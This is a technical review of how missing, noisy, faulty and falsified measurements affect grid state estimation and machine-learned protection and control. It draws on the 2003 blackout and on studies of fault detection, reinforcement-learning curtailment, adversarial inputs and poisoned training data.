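Some wrong records of switch positions have no effect on any reading. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) gives the example of two switches in series. When one is open, the position of the other does not affect the flows. The same is true of the switch for a generator that produces no power. On distribution feeders, *Simultaneous Robust State Estimation, Topology Error Processing, and Outage Detection* (2021) found that the status of a switch next to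 a disconnected section was undetectable because no current passed through it. These errors matter once someone closes the other switch or starts the generator. A learned controller that can operate switches could close that switch itself.

Distribution grids often have too few live meters to be observable. Operators make up the shortfall with *pseudo-measurements*, values taken from forecasts or typical load profiles. The estimator treats them as readings with a large standard deviation, which weakens the test. If the line 2–3 meter in the three-meter example gives way to a pseudo-measurement of 30 MW with a standard deviation of 20 MW, the same 15 MW fault yields

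J = 15² / (2² + 20² + 2²) = 0.55

and passes easily. The estimate for line 1–3 is 74.9 MW, almost exactly the faulty reading. The discrepancy would have to reach about 40 MW to trigger an alarm.

The stated standard deviation may be misleading. *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) points out that pseudo-measurement errors are biased and skewed, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so an estimator can understate its uncertainty. More meters help, but currents, which a controller needs to manage line overloads, can remain harder to estimate than voltages. For low-voltage grids with measurements on all the lines leaving the transformer, *Coupling Scenario-Based Grid Simulations with State Estimation* (2026) gives voltage errors of 0.27 to 0.58 percent but current errors of 1.69 to 9.19 percent.

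### The state estimator in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The regional coordinator MISO was responsible for warning utilities in its area when losing one more component would overload others. It could not do so for most of that afternoon because its state estimator had the wrong status for two lines. The official report is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004).

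At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230-kilovolt line was out of service, but MISO's model still showed it in service because nobody had set up the automatic link for its status. An analyst corrected the record and obtained a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the problem, the analyst had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

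At 14:02 a second line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, touched a tree and tripped. It was in the area of another coordinator, PJM, and MISO's estimator did not receive its status automatically either. Staff restored the trigger at about 14:40, but the estimator could not find a solution. At 15:09 a system engineer suggested that Stuart–Atlanta was the cause, and a MISO operator replied, wrongly, that the line was in service. The engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line in service until about 15:29, when the operator phoned PJM. The estimator was fully automatic again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

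The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on the flows in northern Ohio, where the cascade started. But its wrong status in the estimator kept MISO from calculating that, after a power plant near Cleveland tripped at 13:31, the loss of another major line would cause overloads. The estimator's failure contributed to the blackout by removing this warning. The Task Force considered other causes more important, because the alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, failed without its operators knowing, and several of its lines touched overgrown trees. Each time the estimator ran with a wrong line status, the mismatch or the lack of a solution showed that something was wrong, but people took much longer to find the wrong record.

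### Learned estimators

A neural network can replace the search for a best fit. Trained on past or simulated grid states, it converts readings directly into voltages. It can use correlations in its training data to estimate parts of the grid that have no meters. It also always returns an answer, which avoids the kind of software outage MISO had in 2003 but removes a warning, because a wrong line status no longer stops the software from finding a solution.

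Correlations cannot always make up for missing measurements. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025) notes that the same few readings may correspond to a wide range of grid states. A neural network trained to minimise squared error then tends to estimate the average of those states. Suppose the triangle's only reading is the 90 MW load. On half of the past days all generation was at bus 1, which put 60 MW on line 1–3, and on the other half it was all at bus 2, which put 30 MW on that line. The estimate that minimises squared error is 45 MW, which is below the line's 50 MW limit even though the line is overloaded half the time.

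Researchers have tried to combine learning with the physics. De La Varga, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability*, point out that a network's direct estimate need not satisfy the power-flow equations. Their network instead predicts the missing readings and passes them to an ordinary least-squares estimator. During training, the program minimises

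γ × (error in the estimated state)² + (1 − γ) × (error in the predicted readings)²

where γ is between 0 and 1. The first term makes the network most accurate where accuracy matters for the state. The second keeps the predicted readings realistic, because many different sets of them can lead to similar states. The method beat existing ones on simulated networks of 30 and 33 buses.

The resulting state obeys the physics but may still be wrong. The neural network computes its predictions from the live readings, so a faulty meter can shift the predictions too. If the predictions then agree with the faulty reading, they don't provide the independent check that a second meter would.

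*Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching* (Lin, Palensky and Vergara, 2026) addresses the averaging problem. Its neural network learns only how the power drawn or supplied at substations varies. The program applies the exact power-flow equations, the topology and the readings afterwards, when it generates many possible states. In the triangle example, such a method could return some states with 60 MW on line 1–3 and others with 30 MW. The method also works with a new topology without retraining, but someone still has to supply the correct one.

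Most of this research uses simulated readings, but *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System* (Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural estimator on field data from an unnamed US utility. Only about 133 of the utility's 1,493 buses, or 9 percent, had PMUs. The team took about 70 SCADA snapshots, varied the loads to create 25,000 simulated operating points, and trained the estimator to infer the voltage at every bus from the PMU readings. Each estimate took about 0.2 milliseconds, much less than the 33 milliseconds between readings from a PMU that reports 30 times a second.

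On simulated test cases, the version that used both voltage and current readings had an average angle error of 0.041 degrees. On field data the error was 0.851 degrees, about twenty times as large and above the 0.573-degree limit that the team derived from the PMU standard. The average error in voltage magnitude was 0.4 percent, well within the limit for magnitudes. Tests on simulated data can therefore greatly overstate accuracy, even on the same grid with the same topology.

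When the team retrained the network on loads that varied by only 5 percent around a single snapshot, the angle error on field data fell to 0.177 degrees. This is weaker evidence than the low error suggests, because the snapshot was from 14:30 on the test day, the field data covered the five minutes before it, and the same snapshot provided the reference values for the whole grid. A model that always returned the average of its training states, whatever the readings, might also have scored well. The test included no topology changes, which Moshtagh and colleagues list as future work along with extreme events.

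### Filled gaps and hidden faults

Software often fills gaps before the data reach an estimator or controller. *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* (Jacquod, Pagnier and Gauthier, 2026) used linear regression to infer missing loads from the remaining ones. On real data from the Swiss transmission grid, the typical error for each of the five largest loads was about a quarter of that load's normal variation. The resulting errors in line flows rarely exceeded 10 percent. On synthetic Spanish and German data the errors were millions of times smaller, probably because the synthetic data are more regular than data from real grids.

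The same method failed for generators. When the team removed the largest generator from the synthetic German data, the prediction was only slightly better than guessing. Loads rise and fall together as the weather and time of day change, but a generator's output also depends on contracts, market prices and operators' orders. Jacquod and colleagues note that generators often have backup communication links, so their data go missing less often. When those data do go missing, a controller that shifts generation lacks the values it most needs.

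*Bridging Smart Meter Gaps* (Sartipi, Potenciano Menci and Delgado Fernandez, 2025) compared conventional methods for filling gaps in household meter readings with two general-purpose language models and five large models pre-trained on time series. The time-series models improved accuracy in some cases. Such results depend on which gaps researchers test. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Advanced Imputation Methods for Missing Values* (2026) found that missing smart-meter readings cluster at certain times, including the busy hours from 9:00 to 11:00. Its data exclude meters with continuous outages of more than a week.

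Many meters can also fail together. *The Tethys Dataset* (2026), which covers more than seven years of hourly water-meter data, includes four outages that affected every building at once. Software could not fill those gaps from neighbouring meters, because those meters had no data either. Deleting values at random does not reproduce this kind of outage, which a failed communication hub could also cause on a power grid.

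Software that replaces readings because they look unusual poses the greatest danger. Moshtagh and colleagues check each PMU channel separately against the range in the training data and replace any value outside it with the channel's training average. This reduced voltage errors at the five buses they show. In an earlier simulation on a 118-bus network, *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) corrupted 10 to 50 percent of the inputs and found that a similar correction kept the errors low. Both results concern bad readings, which the range check cannot distinguish from unusual readings caused by a real disturbance.

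Suppose the triangle's normal readings are 30, 30, 60 and 90 MW, and line 1–2 trips. The meters now correctly read 0, 0, 90 and 90. All three line readings are far outside their usual range, so the software replaces each with its average, and the controller receives 30, 30, 60 and 90. These values pass a residual test because they describe a valid state of the grid before the trip. The controller would then shift generation to suit a 60 MW flow on a line that is carrying 90. A safety shield that checks the order against the same estimate would not catch the error.

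Marking replaced values would at least let operators and other programs treat them with caution. Phasor data concentrators should already mark the values they fill in themselves, as *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* describes. Moshtagh and colleagues leave operator flags for replaced readings to future work.

Some learned controllers rely on estimated values from the start. Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, train controllers for batteries in low-voltage grids without a model of the whole network. Each smart meter represents the rest of the grid as one voltage source behind one impedance, and calculates that impedance from two consecutive samples:

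Z = (V₁ − V₂) / (I₂ − I₁)

This assumes the rest of the grid stays the same between samples. If a neighbour's car starts charging in that interval, the voltage drops for a reason unrelated to the household's own current, and the formula gives the wrong impedance. The result is also very sensitive to meter errors when the current barely changes. The design includes a learned correction for errors in the estimated voltage and a separate step that adjusts the batteries' actions so they do not all charge or discharge too much at once.

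Operators can also use predicted values to check the meters. Jacquod and colleagues suggest training a model for each load and comparing its prediction with the live reading, since a large difference may indicate a failed device or an attack. If the same method were applied to line 1–3 after the trip, the operator would see a prediction of 60 MW and a reading of 90 MW.

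## What missing, noisy and wrong data do to learned protection and control

Some bad readings pass every check and reach the learned model. How much harm they do depends on whether the other readings still contain enough information to determine the correct output, and whether the model can produce it from those readings alone.

### A dead meter on the three-bus network

Suppose a model estimates the flow on line 1–3 of the triangle from the meters on lines 1–2 and 2–3. Bus 2 had no generation or load at any time in the training data, so the two meters always agreed. Many weightings of two identical inputs fit such data equally well. Common training methods spread the weight evenly, which here gives

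f₁₃ = f₁₂ + f₂₃

and the correct answer of 60 MW when each meter reads 30 MW.

Then the meter on line 2–3 fails and the control centre records a zero. The model now estimates the flow on line 1–3 at 30 MW, well under the 50 MW limit, while the line still carries 60 MW. No information has been lost, because an engineer who deleted the failed channel and retrained the model would get f₁₃ = 2f₁₂, which is correct again. The model went wrong because it treated the zero as a real flow, and because the two meters' readings no longer had the relationship that held throughout training.

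If both meters fail, the information is lost and retraining cannot help. An experiment that removes a sensor from a trained model therefore measures all of these effects together. Retraining the model after removing the sensor isolates the effect of the lost information.

### Which readings each protection task needs

Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg have tested learned protection against faults (short circuits) on degraded data in several studies, all using simulations of the same small grid. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) describes the public version of the data, which contains 9,022 simulated faults at 90 kilovolts. Two parallel lines connect bus 1 to bus 2, and two more connect bus 2 to bus 3. Each line has a relay at each end, and each of the eight relays measures three voltages and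 three currents, for a total of 48 channels. The simulator records 6,400 samples a second.

Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection*, trained a random forest to detect faults and identify the faulted line. They scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The F1 score for detection was still 0.999 when the forest received only every fiftieth sample. At 6,400 samples a second, that would leave fewer than three per cycle of the alternating current. A fault lowers voltages and raises currents throughout a grid this small, so almost any channel will show it.

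Identifying the faulted line was much more sensitive to missing data. Without current measurements, the F1 score fell by 55.6 percent, mostly because of the grid's layout. Two parallel lines between the same two buses have the same voltage at each end, whichever of them has the fault, and only their currents differ. A model with only voltage data can narrow the fault to a pair of lines but can't distinguish between the two. It would pick the right one about half the time, which is close to the measured loss. Losing data from bus 2, in the middle of the grid, lowered the score by only 9.7 percent, because the relays at the far ends of all four lines still sent data.

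*Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025) tested two other tasks, identifying the type of fault and locating it along the line. When the currents were missing, the average location error rose from 7.8 to 20.6 percent of the line's length. Conventional relays also need currents, because they estimate distance from the ratio of voltage to current, using the fact that the impedance between relay and fault grows with distance. If faults are spread evenly along a line, always guessing the midpoint gives an average error of 25 percent, so losing the currents removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over that guess.

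For fault type, by contrast, the F1 score stayed at 0.99 when either all the currents or all the voltages were missing, but fell to between 0.85 and 0.87 when a single phase was missing. Fault types differ in which of the three phases are short-circuited and whether the ground is involved. The voltages and the currents each show this, so either set can replace the other, but nothing directly replaces a missing phase. Without phase A, for example, a short circuit between A and B can look much like one between B and the ground.

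The earlier study found no effect from losing one phase's measurements, but it simulated only symmetrical three-phase faults. In those faults, all three phases change together and add up to zero, so any two determine the third. Most faults on real overhead lines involve one phase and the ground, and for these the missing measurements matter. A utility that relied on the study would have wrongly concluded that a blown measuring fuse is harmless.

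The location results also show that low accuracy does not necessarily mean the data lack information. In the *Standardized Framework* experiments, a neural network that received readings from all eight relays had an average location error of 10.2 percent. (The December 2025 study got 7.8 percent from the same data with more carefully tuned models.) The error rose to 19.7 percent with the two relays of a single line and to 22.2 percent with one relay. A conventional method that uses synchronised readings from both ends of a line had an error of only 2.7 percent with two relays. Oelhaf and colleagues also gave this method the correct line parameters, the faulted line and the fault type. Even so, the readings from two relays clearly contain much more information about a fault's position than the network extracted.

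### A gap at the end of the window

When a gap occurs matters as well as how long it lasts. The simulated communication failure in Oelhaf and colleagues' May 2025 study lasted 45 milliseconds and hid the end of the data window, which is the part a relay most needs. A gap of the same length at the start would remove little except the pre-fault baseline. With the end missing, a model may still recognise a fault that began before the gap, because the rest of the window contains its first effects. But if the fault began during the gap, the model has only normal readings from before it, and neither retraining nor a better algorithm can recover what happened next.

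Shortening the window does far less damage, provided it still includes the start of the fault. In the *Standardized Framework* tests, lengthening the window from 10 to 50 milliseconds raised the neural network's F1 score for fault type only from 0.985 to 0.990 and cut its location error only from 10.6 to 9.9 percent. However, those tests selected the data using the simulator's record of each fault's start time, which a relay in the field does not have.

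A 45-millisecond gap is also much longer than detection takes. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, measured median delays of 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds for three learned detectors on complete data, excluding communication and breaker time. A detector that had to wait for the gap to end would take about 25 to 35 times as long, and its F1 score would not reflect the delay.

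The same paper gives a reason to be careful with the good detection results. All three detectors had an AUC above 0.999, meaning that each had a more than 99.9 percent probability of scoring a randomly chosen fault window higher than a randomly chosen normal one. But when each detector's threshold was set to allow about one false alarm per thousand normal windows, the best detector missed 0.007 percent of windows with an established fault and the worst missed 1.99 percent, about 280 times as many. The worst one could also stop signalling for up to 475 milliseconds while a fault was still in progress.

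F1 scores near 1 have the same weakness. If losing a sensor raised the best detector's missed windows from 0.007 to 0.1 percent, fourteen times as many, its F1 score would fall by less than 0.0005. The May 2025 result of 0.999 therefore shows that detection does not collapse when samples are scarce, but not that a relay would be as dependable as before.

### Retrained models or broken ones?

Neither of the 2025 studies states whether the team retrained its models for each kind of data loss. Whether they did matters more than any single number reported, because a relay in service has no time to retrain when a sensor fails.

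The results suggest that the models were retrained. In the May study, some scores rose slightly when channels were removed. That can happen when a new model has fewer irrelevant inputs to fit, but it would be odd for a model that was already trained. The December study ran a neural network on windows with fewer samples. Such a network has a fixed number of inputs, so a shorter window normally requires a new network or some way of filling the missing inputs. The strongest evidence is the F1 score of 0.99 without any currents or without any voltages. A network trained on both would be unlikely to keep working almost perfectly after losing half of its inputs.

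If so, the two studies measure how much information the remaining sensors provide, which helps in deciding where to install sensors or which ones need a backup. For a relay that loses its current measurements during a storm, their results give only the best case, and the real drop in performance could be much larger.

The values a relay substitutes for missing data would then matter too. A raw waveform swings around zero, so a flat line at zero is close to its average. Zeros are a bigger problem for a model that uses calculated features. If one feature is the voltage magnitude, normally 1.0 per unit with a standard deviation of 0.05, a dead channel gives 0, which is twenty standard deviations below average and resembles a severe short circuit right beside the relay. A real fault like that would also produce a very high current, but here the current is normal. The training data contain no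 such combination, so training did not determine how the model should respond to it.

Poor reporting is common in this field. Oelhaf and colleagues cite their earlier review of 119 studies of machine learning for protection, which found that 52.1 percent did not even state the sampling frequency and only 1.7 percent released code or models.

### Clean training, bad test data

The *Standardized Framework* paper removes the ambiguity for three kinds of measurement error. The team trained each model once on clean data, then tested it on altered data without adjusting it. The first alteration was random noise. The second imitated current transformer saturation, which cuts off the tops of the waveform when a fault current is too large for the transformer's iron core to reproduce. The third shifted each relay's data in time by a random whole number of samples. One sample is 0.16 milliseconds, or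 2.8 degrees of a 50 Hz cycle.

The table gives results for two models with 20 milliseconds of data. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. "Worst" means the most harmful of the alterations and strengths tested.

| Task | Model | Clean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault location, average error in percent of line length | Neural network | 10.2 | 24.4 |
| Fault location, average error in percent of line length | Boosted trees | 14.8 | 20.6 |
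| Fault type, F1 score | Neural network | 0.991 | 0.959 |
| Fault type, F1 score | Boosted trees | 0.745 | 0.274 |

The neural network located faults more accurately than the boosted trees on clean data but less accurately on the most damaging data, where it did hardly better than a program that always answers "the middle". In identifying fault type, the boosted trees' performance collapsed when noise had a tenth of the signal's power. A utility that chose a model by its score on clean data would have chosen correctly for fault type but possibly incorrectly for location.

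Saturation did the most damage to location. Random noise pushes individual samples up and down, and a model that combines many samples can average much of it away. Saturation always makes a large current look smaller. A conventional relay that divides voltage by current would place the fault too far away, and extra samples with the same distortion would not correct it. The timing is also unfortunate, because this error appears during large fault currents, exactly when the relay has to decide. (The simulated version was a simple cut-off at a fixed fraction of the peak, which is cruder than what a real transformer does.)

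The time shifts change only the relative timing of the waveforms from different relays. Each waveform keeps its correct shape and size, so checking each relay separately would not reveal the fault.

Distorted current measurements may be worse than none. The neural network's error was 24.4 percent with saturated currents, compared with 20.6 percent without currents in Oelhaf and colleagues' December 2025 study. The comparison is loose because the two papers tuned their models differently and the December models were probably retrained. But it is consistent with the dead-meter example, in which a model that had never received the faulty channel would have done better than one that relied on it.

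### Curtailment with one bus in ten measured

On a distribution grid, a controller often has very few measurements with which to recognise a problem and choose an action. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) simulated a real German low-voltage grid with measurements at only 10 percent of its buses. They used synthetic operating conditions to represent a future with more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. The controller had to curtail devices when the grid exceeded its operating limits.

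The design uses a random forest to detect violations anywhere on the grid from the few available readings. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, sets how much power to curtail, but only if the first detects a violation. A version without the first step, trained for just as long, curtailed more power in total but still left more violations, partly because it acted when there was no violation.

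Hoppe and colleagues tested the effects of measurement noise and wrong line parameters, simulating both much as they would occur in use. They added the noise only after training and calculated the result of each action from the true state of the grid. For the wrong parameters, they trained a separate controller on a grid model whose line parameters contained random errors with a spread of 5 percent, then tested it on the grid with the correct parameters.

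| Test | False alarms | Missed violations | Reduction in total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate data and model | 7 (0.2%) | 4 (0.3%) | 98.9% |
| Half noise | 20 (0.6%) | 10 (0.7%) | 98.9% |
| Full noise | 49 (1.4%) | 15 (1.2%) | 98.8% |
| Wrong line parameters | 4 (0.1%) | 119 (9.2%) | 79.6% |

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives an average violation of 0.0030 per unit without control and 0.00046 with wrong line parameters, a reduction of 84.7 percent, but states the reduction as 79.6 percent, including in its conclusion. The version without the first step has the same average of 0.00046 but a stated reduction of 90.9 percent, so at least one entry must be wrong. The number of violations is also unclear. The paper counts 726 cases before control, but its figure of 119 missed cases as 9.2 percent of all violations implies about 1,300. The cases left after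 control, 60 with accurate data and 301 with wrong parameters, could therefore be 8 and 41 percent of the total or 5 and 23 percent. These inconsistencies do not change the order of the results. A cautious reading is that wrong parameters left between 15 and 20 percent of the total violation in place, compared with about 1 percent for noise.

Noise increased both false alarms and missed violations, as one would expect from an error that is equally likely to raise or lower a reading. Wrong parameters, however, multiplied missed violations by thirty and slightly reduced false alarms. Hoppe and colleagues conclude that their faulty grid model made the lowest voltages look higher than they were, which also taught the second model to curtail too little.

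A small error in the training model's resistance can give cases near a voltage limit the wrong label. Suppose the last measured bus on a feeder is at 0.980 per unit and the voltage drops by another 0.031 before the end of the feeder. The last customer then has 0.949, just below a limit of 0.95. If the model's resistance is 5 percent too low, the simulated drop is only 0.0295, so the simulator calculates 0.9505 for the last customer and labels the case "no violation". It gives the same wrong label every time the case comes up in training, so the classifier learns the wrong boundary with full confidence. Better meters would not help, because the measured 0.980 was correct.

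The team drew the parameter errors at random, but the results look like those of an error that stays the same from case to case. Most of the missed violations were close to the limit, as in this example, and so were most of the violations that remained after control. A smaller group was more serious, with large violations and no curtailment. The two-step design allows this because the second model acts only when the first detects a violation.

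The test may also be milder than reality. If the errors differ at random from line to line, they partly cancel along a feeder, so a 5 percent error in each of nine equal sections becomes less than 2 percent for the whole. The errors would not cancel if a utility had the wrong cable type on record for an entire street. Hoppe and colleagues did not test wrong topology, which they list as future work along with tests on other grids and with field data. Their good result for noise applies to random noise of the strength they tested, and does not show what would happen with errors chosen by an attacker to do harm.

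### When estimation error hides the effect of an action

In reinforcement learning, bad data can do harm before the controller is used on a grid. The training algorithm learns by comparing the results of different actions. If these results are estimates, the algorithm cannot distinguish errors in the estimates from effects of the actions.

Liu and colleagues had this problem with their household batteries. During training, each smart meter used a simplified circuit model of the grid to predict the voltage after the battery charged or discharged. The model assumed that nothing else on the street changed between samples, though they were 15 minutes apart. On a simulated 18-bus network, the error in the predicted voltage ranged from 0.2 to 2,500 percent after the team excluded the most extreme values, including a prediction of about 100 times the normal voltage.

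The team corrected the predictions in two stages. They first used polynomials fitted to historical data to bring the estimate back into a plausible range, which reduced the typical error to about ±4 percent. Liu and colleagues report that the remaining sudden spikes prevented the controllers from distinguishing voltage changes caused by their own actions from those introduced by the estimate. A neural network then removed most of the spikes and reduced the error to about 2 percent.

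Even a 2 percent error in the estimated voltage is large when the acceptable range runs from 0.95 to 1.05. The reward includes a large penalty whenever the estimate is outside these limits. Suppose the true voltage is 0.940 and discharging the battery would raise it to 0.955, which is within the limits. If the estimate after discharging is 1 percent too low, the controller sees 0.945 and receives the penalty. If the controller does nothing and the estimate is 2 percent too high, it sees 0.959 and receives no penalty. Training on these two trials would favour doing nothing.

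Random errors of this kind average out over enough trials. To separate two actions whose effects on the voltage differ by δ, when each estimate has a random error with standard deviation σ, the training program needs roughly

n = 8σ² / δ²

trials of each action. (This makes the difference between the two averages twice its standard error.) Take δ = 0.015 as in the example. If "about 2 percent" means two standard deviations, then σ is 0.01 and four trials are enough. At 4 percent it takes about fifteen. With uncorrected errors of, say, σ = 0.5, it would take nearly 9,000, and that is for one comparison under one set of conditions.

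Errors that depend on the controller's action do not average out, however long the controller trains. If the meter's estimate of the impedance is consistently too high, every battery discharge seems to raise the voltage more than it really does, and the controller learns to discharge too little. Liu and colleagues noticed such an error after the first correction. The simplified circuit did not respond to the battery as the real network would, so they gave the neural network the battery's action as an input.

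With both corrections, training took about a third as long as with a full power-flow model, and the final reward differed by about 30 percent. This gap is hard to interpret because the program calculated one reward from estimated voltages and the other from exact ones, so part of it may come from worse decisions and part from wrong scoring of good ones. In a better test, which ran the trained controllers on the simulated network with voltages from a full power flow, each controller working alone reduced the number of voltage violations. The voltage at one bus still fell below 0.95 at times because the battery had reached its maximum power.

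### Training with simulated sensor loss

One remedy is to blank out random channels during training, so that the model learns to do without them. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) compared two versions of an event detector with eight sensor channels, one trained normally and one trained with simulated sensor loss. With all channels working, both had an AUC of 1.000. With four channels removed, the normal version fell to 0.741 because it had come to depend heavily on individual channels, while the other fell only to 0.982.

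With seven of the eight channels removed, the scores were 0.543 and 0.586, while guessing would score 0.5. One channel may contain too little information, or the training may rarely have removed so many at once. The study covers event detection in several domains, so it is only indirect evidence about relays and grid controllers. Oelhaf and colleagues list this kind of training as future work for fault protection.

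The method also needs a suitable model. Take the estimate for line 1–3 again, and suppose the training program sets each of the two meters to zero in 20 percent of the examples, independently of the other. If the model can only multiply both readings by a fixed weight and add them up, the weight with the smallest squared error is

w = 2 / (1 + q)

where q is the probability that a meter works. With q = 0.8 the weight is 1.11. The estimate is then 67 MW when both meters work and 33 MW when one is dead, against a true flow of 60 MW. The model has become worse on good data and has gained almost nothing on bad data.

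A more flexible model can learn to add the two readings unless one is zero, in which case it doubles the other. This gives 60 MW in both cases. The rule fails when a zero reading is correct. Suppose a new customer at bus 2 takes 30 MW while demand at bus 3 falls to 30 MW. Line 2–3 now carries nothing, and lines 1–2 and 1–3 carry 30 MW each. The original model, which added the readings, would correctly report 30 MW. The model trained on simulated sensor loss treats the zero as a meter failure and reports 60 MW, an overload that does not exist.

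A separate input that marks each channel as present or missing would resolve this if the marks are correct. PMU status words are too unreliable to provide these marks, but software can at least detect blanks and explicit "not a number" entries directly.

Training on simulated sensor loss does not prepare a model for saturated currents or wrong line parameters, the errors that did the most damage in the Erlangen location tests and the German curtailment study. Saturated currents leave no readings missing, and wrong line parameters do not change the readings at all. Training would have to simulate these errors specifically, which requires some idea of their size and usual direction.

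## Tampered measurements, poisoned training data and restricted data sharing

An attacker can choose which readings to falsify and when, whereas a broken meter produces errors at random. An attacker with access to the training data can build errors into the model, where they stay until someone retrains or repairs it. Utilities keep much of their data confidential, partly to make attacks harder, which also keeps it from people who build and test learned controllers.

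### A congestion controller with falsified inputs

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested how falsified inputs affect a learned controller for congestion management. They ran a controller trained by others on a simulated 14-bus grid for 35 episodes, each lasting up to four weeks (8,064 five-minute steps). They altered only the controller's readings of generation, load and line flow, not the simulated grid itself, so any harm came from the controller's own actions.

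One program imitated failures of SCADA or state estimation. At each step it started a new fault with a fixed probability, set between 20 and 100 percent. Each fault affected one reading and lasted half an hour on average. A fifth of the faults set the reading to zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random factor. Another program shifted all readings at every step by up to 10 percent to make the controller's best action look worse. A third program, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to do lasting damage, could wait, replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or shift readings by up to 10 percent to steer the controller towards a particular action.

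The table compares the results with undisturbed runs. "Recovery" is the average time the grid took to return towards its undisturbed state after a disturbance.

| Altered inputs | Total reward and survival time | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance per step | Above 90% of normal | 6 | 28 hours |
| Random faults, 100% chance per step | Not both above 90% | 34 | 25 hours |
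| Small shifts at every step | Above 90% | 2 | 38 hours |
| Trained adversary | Below 30% | 53 | 88 hours |

The third main measure, reward per action, also fell below 30 percent under the adversary. It dropped under random faults too, because the controller took more actions to earn the same reward. It rose above 120 percent under the small shifts.

At the highest fault rate, a new fault began at every step and lasted six steps on average, so about six readings were wrong at any time. The adversary could replace only three. It changed about 1.6 times as many decisions as these random faults did, but the grid failed in less than a third of the usual time, so which decisions it changed mattered more than how many. A good score under random faults is therefore little evidence about the worst case, because it measures average performance. If one combination of readings in ten thousand leads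 to a blackout, random tests will rarely hit it, but an adversary who has found it can use it repeatedly.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the adversary could also make much larger changes than the program that shifted every reading. A control centre might well notice a sudden zero or an absurdly large number. The team took the 10 percent limit from earlier research as the size of error that state estimation cannot detect, but that size depends on which parts of the grid have meters. On the triangle, a 10 percent error on line 1–3 is 6 MW, which goes undetected when only the lines have meters. With a fourth meter on the load, the error is detected, because J reaches 6.0, just over the threshold of 5.99.

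Tjhay and colleagues also assumed an adversary that could intercept the controller's inputs and had practised against the same controller in the same simulator. A real attacker would need copies of both, or a long time undetected inside the control centre. The simulation had no operator who might refuse a strange recommendation. It covered one controller on one very small grid, and 35 episodes leave considerable noise. The average gap in reward, for example, was nearly three times as large at a 40 percent fault rate as at 60 percent. The fall from above 90 to below 30 percent is too large to be noise of this kind, but smaller differences mean little.

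### Misidentified events

A grid needs more generation when it suddenly loses a power plant and less when it loses a large load, so a classifier that confuses the two events would suggest the opposite of what the grid needs. In *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024) trained two classifiers to tell these events apart on a synthetic 500-bus grid with 95 PMUs. An attacker who knew the classifier exactly and could read all the measurements could reverse almost every answer, pushing accuracy close to zero, by falsifying measurements from only two or three PMUs.

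The attack was less effective when the attacker had historical data from the same grid but did not know the classifier. In that setting, logistic regression did worse than the more complex boosted trees. Bahwal's dissertation at Arizona State University, *Machine Learning Algorithms for Secure and Reliable Electric Grid Operations and Control* (2026), concludes that simpler models are generally more vulnerable. This is probably because logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, so one direction of change pushes every event towards the wrong answer, whereas in boosted trees a change has no effect until a feature crosses a threshold.

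This is a reason not to assume that an easily interpreted model is safe, but it is weak evidence that complexity protects a model. Both classifiers failed almost completely against the fully informed attacker in 2024. The attack designed for boosting also relied on what Bahwal and colleagues call a crude approximation, so its mixed results against logistic regression are weak evidence about either model.

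Falsified readings need not look extreme. *QSTAformer* (2025), a paper on assessing voltage stability with machine learning, tests attacks no larger than the normal measurement error of PMUs. A check based only on the size of a change could not distinguish these attacks from noise.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means corrupting the data or labels from which a model learns. An attacker needs access to the archive, the labelling process or the training program, but may not need any access afterwards. Failed sensors can also poison a training set by accident, as Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework*.

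*Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Haider, Nadeem and Rahman, 2026) simulates a 34-bus distribution feeder with learned controllers for ten car chargers and five solar inverters. After training on false labels, the charging controller demanded full power whatever the state of the grid. Over one simulated day, the chargers drew 500 kW instead of an average of 27 kW, and the lowest voltage fell from 0.947 to 0.929 per unit. At least one bus was outside the voltage limits at every time step, compared with 3.5 percent of steps before the attack. Averaged over both types of controller and five runs, the paper reports violations at 61 percent of steps under attack. The simulated attacker also controlled how the training program ran and when it stopped, which requires much more access than editing labels. A basic acceptance test should also catch a controller that always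 demands full power.

A standard repair method, which removes the influence of bad training examples, restored most of the controller's accuracy on clean data, but the chargers still drew 115 kW and the voltage stayed below its lower limit all day. The feeder returned to normal with the team's own method, which also penalises physically impossible outputs during the repair. Reverting to a copy of the model from before the attack or retraining from scratch also worked. Because low prediction error does not show that a repair worked, engineers need to test the repaired controller in a power-flow simulation.

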